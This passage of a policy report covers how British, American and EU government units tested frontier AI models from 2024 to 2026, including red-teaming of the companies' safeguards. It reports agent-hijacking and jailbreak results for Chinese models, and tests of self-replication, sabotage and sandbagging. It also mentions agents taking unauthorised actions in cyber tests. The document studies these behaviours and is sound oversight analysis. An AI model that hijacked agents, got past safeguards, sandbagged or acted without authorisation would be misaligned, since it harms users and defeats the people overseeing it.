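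On 5 May 2026 the unit, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also said that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs".

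The agreements appear to have changed between 2024 and 2026, judging by NIST's two announcements. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research and giving feedback jointly with the British. In 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about international competition in AI, and did not mention Britain. The new memoranda may still include the British link, since a press release can omit things that an agreement contains.

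NIST also reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Like the British total of 16 models, this figure does not separate tests before release from later ones. Several of the evaluations could concern the same model. NIST did not say how many had led a developer to change anything.

An agreement can also focus more on methods than on particular models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that the company and NIST will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial assessments, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. Shared datasets make results easier to compare, but they also mean that the company knows part of the test in advance.

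### The British arrangements

The British institute relied at first on what companies had promised at Bletchley and on its American counterpart. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two institutes' agreement of April 2024 covered joint testing, sharing access to models and exchanging expert staff.

Direct partnerships with companies followed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025 that it was expanding its partnership with UK AISI. Microsoft's partnership came on 5 May 2026, the same day as its American agreement. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, tests of how well safeguards work, and research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's account of its American agreement does not mention this last subject. Microsoft says the two agreements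 together include work to test its frontier models, but its description of the British one covers only research and gives no schedule for handing over a model.

### What the terms cover and leave open

The American agreements allow tests before a model's release, but NIST has not said how long before. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", outsiders who get it early. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. A classified process would set the level of cyber capability at which a model qualifies. The administration had earlier considered 90 days, according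 to Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

NIST says that developers "frequently" give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. It doesn't say which developers do so, or whether the memoranda require it.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning facilities and computers approved for secret material. Evaluators there can ask a model about real weapons or methods of attack without exposing the questions. Much of the knowledge needed to grade the answers is held elsewhere in government, so CAISI convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

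NIST has not said which agencies join which tests, or whether developers hand over model weights for classified work. It is also unclear how much a company learns after a test. This could be a problem because engineers can't easily fix a fault they lack the clearance to hear about.

Even less is public about how the two sides protect each other's secrets. In its announcements, NIST doesn't say how long the unit may keep a company's documents, who may read them, or whether the company may keep the unit's questions. The British institute's code names and separated teams, which it described in a 2024 post, are still among the few publicly known precautions.

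In the joint tests of 2024 and 2025, the developer received the findings before the public did. This is normal good practice for a flaw in a product that people are using, since publishing it first would help attackers. The two institutes later published their own reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but NIST does not say in its announcements whether a unit may publish against a developer's wishes, or whether the developer may remove passages first.

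These announcements give the government no power to delay a release because of a test finding. The June order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company may still choose to delay a release after a bad report. The access period may also add time before a release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for it in their release plans.

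### The safeguard tests of 2025

The best evidence of how the agreements work in practice comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Both companies describe working with the American and British units on safeguards and giving them much deeper access than testers had reported having in 2024.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the British institute began testing the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, in July and of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers:

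- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the ability to switch off particular protections and test the rest separately.

The testers looked for ways past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations when earlier results showed they were needed. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train the classifiers (the models that sort harmful content from harmless). OpenAI does not say that it fixed everything in the reports.

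CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later tested the security of the released product. During this work it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's account of the sequence suggests that the flaws were in a product already on sale, which supports the argument for testing after release as well as before.

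Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both units tested several versions of the system, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. Anthropic supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could start with the easiest target and work up. It also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked and use them to judge how close an attempt had come to succeeding. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

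Anthropic patched some of the faults the units found. It restructured its safeguards in response to one finding, because a patch would have stopped a single attack but not similar ones. The company was still working on another fault when it published the post.

This access gave testers advantages that criminals would not have, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own arrangement. For example, the British testers could keep trying after an ordinary user would have been banned, because the company's system for banning accounts was switched off. The number of faults they found is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was, though it gives a better idea of how many weaknesses a well-informed team could find in time for the company to fix them.

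According to OpenAI, the institute judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end of testing, anyone developing an attack that worked across the whole system would probably have triggered enough warnings to be banned. The testers had spent months helping to improve the system they were judging, so they knew it better than any newcomer could but were no longer outsiders to it.

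UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems. These aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict while a fault remains unfixed, because officials may want to warn people about it while the developer would rather have time to fix it without publicity.

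Both companies concluded that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before a launch. Their posts support this, since the testers needed weeks to learn each system. An ongoing partnership also makes the tester rely more on the company to keep providing meetings, documents and special versions of its systems.

### Scale AI and DualChem

In February 2025 US AISI tried another way to get more testing done, agreeing to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation tools for businesses and governments. Under the plan Scale announced, a developer of any size could have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive, and would still struggle to meet demand.

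Developers can choose what to share, which is a weakness for a government that wants to know about risks. If they share good results and withhold bad ones, the results officials see will make the models look safer than they are.

The partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in late October 2026, about 20 months later. By then the American unit had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the two worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a government body and a company do research together. In its first announcement, Scale had suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Scale later asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

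DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models, which answered about 50% correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the sampling error on such scores is about four points either way, far less than on the 40 cyber challenges of 2024.

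Models' assessments of how harmful a question could be often differed from experts' assessments. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use. Answering is not in itself a failure, since a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists. But the researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such pattern.

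Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the purpose was partly to measure how much "uplift" a novice gets. But a set of questions cannot measure uplift itself, and FedScoop's account includes no score for human chemists to compare with the models' 50%.

A commercial supplier can hire experts faster than a civil service department. Scale also kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government chose.

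The work he described was both a public benefit and a line of business. A supplier that also serves private customers may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses one of them, and the government has to trust the supplier to keep the test away from anyone training a model. Nothing in FedScoop's report suggests that Scale has misused the arrangement. The government could reduce these risks by holding the questions itself, paying a second team to repeat some of the tests, and publishing the supplier's other interests.

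Scale's claim that governments need not build their own testing now looks weaker, because CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations five months before the partnership produced its first benchmark. Outside suppliers are probably most useful for question sets, which a government can specify and check. They seem less suited to the work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025, which depended on secret expertise and on the companies' willingness to give a government access to their systems.

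### Dependence on goodwill

A unit that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to keep quiet about faults in the current one. Even without suppressing findings outright, it can soften its wording, wait for a fix before publishing, or choose a less awkward subject, and the public would have no way of knowing. This objection is hard to test because the only evidence available is the published reports.

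The objection partly applies to the 2025 posts. The companies published the accounts themselves, when they were ready, and the British institute's own short post sent readers to their websites. Nearly every flaw described in the two accounts came with a fix. But OpenAI also disclosed that government testers had broken its product's security, which it could have kept private.

Other cases count against the objection. In November 2024 the two institutes named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that public jailbreaks usually got past its built-in safeguards. In the summer of 2026 the British institute published a report on unauthorised actions by agents in its own cyber tests, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. The report was bad news for Anthropic, whose cooperation the institute still needed, and for the institute itself, which had run the tests. However, Anthropic had recently disclosed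 similar incidents, so the institute risked less by being candid.

Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time an Anthropic model had gone out without the institute's pre-release tests. No one has produced evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for the institute's report, though the order of events invites that suspicion. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The limited release does not fully explain why the institute was left out, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and had still let the institute test it, as Ticong (2026) pointed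 out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that trust gets evaluators deeper and earlier access than a regulator could expect. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, made a version of this argument in May 2026, after Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the EU. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, he called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said that the British institute had a proven track record. The 2025 tests are good evidence for his view, because companies gave the two units their monitors' reasoning and lists of known vulnerabilities, which they are unlikely to have volunteered to a body that could fine them.

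Events later in September 2026 showed a limit to this reply. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior American official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

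The institute kept some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers. The United States could still have a policy of testing models first, if its review finished early enough to leave the British some time. Under that policy, the British would get only the days left before release, and nobody has promised them any. A good relationship with OpenAI would not prevent a delay caused by the American government.

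The American unit, CAISI, also has agreements that are voluntary on paper, but its access depends much less on goodwill than British access to American models does, because the US government buys AI, controls exports and can put pressure on companies in other ways. A Mondaq article said that taking part in the June framework might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Cooperating with CAISI does not guarantee good treatment, however. CIO Dive reported that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 despite the company's partnership with CAISI.

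Some developers also have financial ties to the British institute. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control, and Microsoft contributed too. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put the total at more than £27 million. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department, listed a Google DeepMind scientist among the project's advisers. The money does not pay for tests of the donors' models, so it is weak evidence of influence. Still, the institute depends on companies for access, and it would look more independent if it did not also take their money.

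By September 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the units test, was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Legislation could settle several points that the memoranda leave to goodwill, such as how many days a tester gets and whether it may publish without the company's consent. An American law would do little for the British institute unless it also provided for foreign testers.

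## New names and new priorities in London and Washington (2025)

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing units. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. British ministers said the work would stay the same. The US commerce secretary called his change a reform and added tasks that had more to do with competition than with danger.

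### London drops bias

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would study. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

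In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is not quite right, because the institute's founding paper, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in 2023, made effects on society one of four areas for early evaluations and listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among those effects. Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

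The February press release also left out another of the four areas, loss of control, which is the possibility that people can no longer restrain an AI system. But Kyle raised the issue in Parliament, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The government used the same press release to announce both a new remit for the body that tests Anthropic's models and a commercial partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Testing and promotion were still separate jobs, because a different team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the partnership.

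The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised a different objection. The institute, an American research group, took the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. However, the press release referred only to assessing risks, and defence scientists can help test a model without anyone putting it into a weapon.

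### Washington writes a new job description

The American unit's earlier mandate was broad. In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategy for it based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the unit was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination.

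Howard Lutnick, her successor under President Trump, set out the unit's new mandate in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The word "safety" appears in it only as part of the unit's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The unit would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks".

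The table compares the British priorities before and after the change with the American mandate of June 2025.

| Subject | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyber-attack | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Not in the press release; raised by Kyle in Parliament | Not named |
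| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not named |
| Manipulation and effects on democracy | Included | Not named as a research area | Only "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the four priorities | Added | Not named |
| Models from abroad | No separate task | Test models from any country | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption and possible backdoors |
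| Other countries' regulation | No task | No task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The last row shows the biggest change. A body that represents American companies' interests against foreign regulators has a different relationship with the EU's AI Office from one that only compares test methods with it. The U.S. Department of Commerce also wanted the unit to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards, which is an odd aim because standards are supposed to be accepted on their merits.

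Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie saw the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both views have evidence behind them. The tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and the agreements with companies survived, but almost everything new in the mandate concerned competition with other countries.

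### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The plan gave CAISI a much longer list of jobs, most of them shared with other agencies:

- evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, in partnership with their developers
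- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
- look for backdoors and other security flaws in adversaries' AI, and assess how widely people use it and who is ahead
- help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects
- help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings on the subject at least twice a year
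- contribute to standards for secure data centres and to plans for responding to AI incidents
- help AI companies protect their technology from theft and sabotage.

The plan also partly restored a subject that Lutnick's list had left out. It proposed that the Pentagon's research agency, in collaboration with CAISI, lead a research programme on AI control and interpretability (working out why a model does what it does). It justified this on military grounds, because commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Researchers worried about loss of control would want much of the same work done.

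These were recommended actions, and none gave CAISI power to demand a model from an American company.

### Whether the work changed

British ministers had dropped bias and discrimination, on which UK AISI had published little or nothing in the twelve months before its renaming. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of its posts, allows a rough check. For that period, it includes the institute's testing software, results on chemistry, biology, cyber and safeguards, the two joint reports with the Americans, and several pieces on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), but no post devoted to bias or discrimination.

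The institute's work on loss of control grew instead. In March 2025 it described its technical approach to misuse and loss of control, and in April it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Studies of monitoring, sabotage and sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms in a test) followed. The institute also studied what chatbots tell voters, how they persuade, and whether they flatter their users, so much of the old "societal impacts" work continued after ministers had stopped mentioning it. Its work under the new criminal remit included a post on AI-generated child abuse material and a framework for testing how models assist fraud. Judging by these publications, Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change was broadly true, though they don't show which projects lost staff or never started.

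The American unit's publications changed more visibly. Under its old name, the unit published draft guidance for developers and the two test reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. As CAISI, it continued to test American models, and developers described some of that work in September 2025, but its most prominent public reports on named models were now about Chinese ones. The British and American units' next joint report on a model, published in July 2026, was also about a Chinese one.

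### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). The last of these is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. The testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

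The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. A later CAISI report (2025) gives scores of 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40% for V3.1 on Cybench, a set of cyber challenges. The gap was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

The same table shows that American models were not always better. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model that people could also download, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on the two cyber tests. A company choosing between open-weight models in autumn 2025 on capability alone might reasonably have preferred DeepSeek for anything except security work.

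CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

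Those are large differences, though weak protection against jailbreaks was hardly a Chinese peculiarity, as the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

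### Later reports and a narrowing gap

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship, though most foreign users would encounter less of it than a test in Chinese alone would indicate.

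Based on its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI. CAISI's results placed the model near GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results suggested it matched American models that were two months old.

The method behind the eight months comes from school examinations. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of the one and the difficulty of the other together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

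pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 has an even chance.

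A single ability score hides how much the gap between two models varies from test to test. GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and different subjects or weights would have given a different number of months.

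V4 also reversed the finding on price. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged that the model, from another Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability matched that of an American model six months older, and its cyber ability matched that of one only four months older. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks in building working exploits without the malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

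The British and American units then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber-attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that K3, given initial access, finished a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts. This shows that K3 can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that the network had no active defenders. In a separate set of 41 exploit tasks, K3 achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved 20.

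### Industrial rivalry or measurement

Lutnick's introduction to the first report gives some reason to suspect that these reports served American industry. He said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". The price comparisons and download counts make sense for a trade department but have no obvious purpose in safety testing. CAISI also tested for the Chinese government's narratives but not for the US government's.

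The safeguard comparisons have a more technical problem, because CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. It tested the American models as offered to the public, with the companies' filters on. The comparison is fair for businesses that would host GLM-5.2 themselves, and for criminals, who would do the same. It may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI warned could give different results.

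The measurements still have much in their favor. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also published findings favorable to the models, such as V4's lower price and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American AI, separately found that GLM-5.2 and V4 were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

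CAISI can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and a Chinese developer can't punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. CAISI lacks this freedom with American developers, which may partly explain why it criticizes DeepSeek bluntly in public but reports privately to American companies, even if Lutnick gave no instruction to do so.

The scores look sound enough to use, with caution about private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Politics mainly affected which questions CAISI was told to ask and how senior officials interpreted the results. A buyer worried about hijacked agents had good reason to take the 2025 results seriously. Lutnick's broader claim did not hold up well, since within a year CAISI's own reports showed Chinese models only months behind and sometimes cheaper.

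### The network and the bilateral pacts

In May 2024 Raimondo announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices, which were to meet near San Francisco later that year. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that also omits "safety". "Measurement" may have replaced it because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count errors.

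The network's joint testing has focused on method. An exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025 tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Agents suit joint work because their scores depend so much on the test set-up that two institutes could get different results from the same model. In 2026 the network moved on to written guidance. NIST announced a list of key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI, and the members met in Seoul in July to continue that work.

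The network's members have different laws, languages and relations with Washington, so detailed cooperation has tended to be between two countries at a time. Britain, which also has a partnership with the United States, agreed to work with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and with Canada's institute that May. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on frontier models' capabilities, work on best practice and exchange research findings, and may exchange staff. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security on 30 June.

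The announcement of the Australian memorandum doesn't mention sharing access to models, which the 2024 British–American agreement covered. Australia can offer Britain researchers and a second opinion, but it has no leading developer whose unreleased models it could share.

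## How the European Union built its safety unit (2024 to mid-2026)

Like Australia, the European Union is concerned mostly with models built by companies elsewhere. But the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so the Commission does not depend on another government to share access. It needed people who could test models and people who could turn the results into legal cases, but the AI Office had few testers when it opened in June 2024. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

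### Six units and two advisers

Four of the AI Office's six units have little to do with testing. One funds research in AI and robotics, one coordinates innovation policy, one promotes uses such as weather modelling, and one, added after the launch, covers health. The other two deal with the rules for general-purpose models.

The AI Safety unit does the technical work. Jackson (2024), in *What is the EU's AI Office?*, described its job as developing ways to test for systemic risks and finding measures to reduce them. The Regulation and Compliance unit makes sure the Act applies the same way across the member states, investigates infringements and administers sanctions.

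The Commission can evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, because a model can turn out to be dangerous even if its provider tested it carefully and reported honestly. A careless report could also be an infringement even if the model harms nobody.

The Office also has an adviser for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, who supports the assessment of general-purpose models. The scientific post stayed empty for a long time after applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission at one stage considered filling it from its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the credentials and that a weak appointment would put off other scientists. The job eventually went to an outsider, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving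 that automated systems behave as intended. He took the post as the Union began enforcing key parts of the Act, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

The safety unit also does some research. Nine people from the AI Office and two from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, helped write a 2026 paper in *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Proportionality is a principle of EU law that bars an authority from imposing a heavier burden than its purpose requires. A regulator may therefore have to convince a court that a demanding test was necessary. This constraint doesn't apply to voluntary testers, who can request any test because the company is free to refuse.

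### Forty people

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, submitted a question doubting that the Union had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

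The Office had meant to reach about that size six months earlier. It planned to start with 60 existing Commission officials and fill another 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. By autumn 2025 the Office had about 125 people and hoped to recruit 35 more before January, for a total of 160.

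Pay was one reason the AI Office struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed very little. That might attract an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn over a million dollars, and the Commission's pay scales leave little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must also be EU citizens. Officials felt some pressure to balance nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required it.

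These restrictions were looser at the British institute, which could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer reported that at least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. The safety unit could attract good people too, including Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute and Simon Möller from Google, but in autumn 2025 it still had no head.

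In late 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the Office "massively understaffed". It had about 85 people, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200 on that work alone, and the numbers in June 2026 were still far below his target.

How much the shortage matters depends on what the unit has to do. Forty people are enough to read the reports of the handful of companies that build the most capable models, and to test a few models well. They would struggle to work with several companies at once in the way OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025, with weekly or daily contact for months. A regulator's testers also have work that British testers don't, such as documenting each result well enough to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers.

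### Buying tests from outside

The Commission tried to fill part of the gap with contractors. Its 2025 tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divided the work into six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million.

| Lot | Subject | Winners and their partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (€1.8 million) | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
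| 2 | Cyber-attack (€2 million) | |
| 3 | Loss of control | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI among the subcontractors, for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing agents | |

The sums for the first two lots come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, that urged AI safety organisations to bid.

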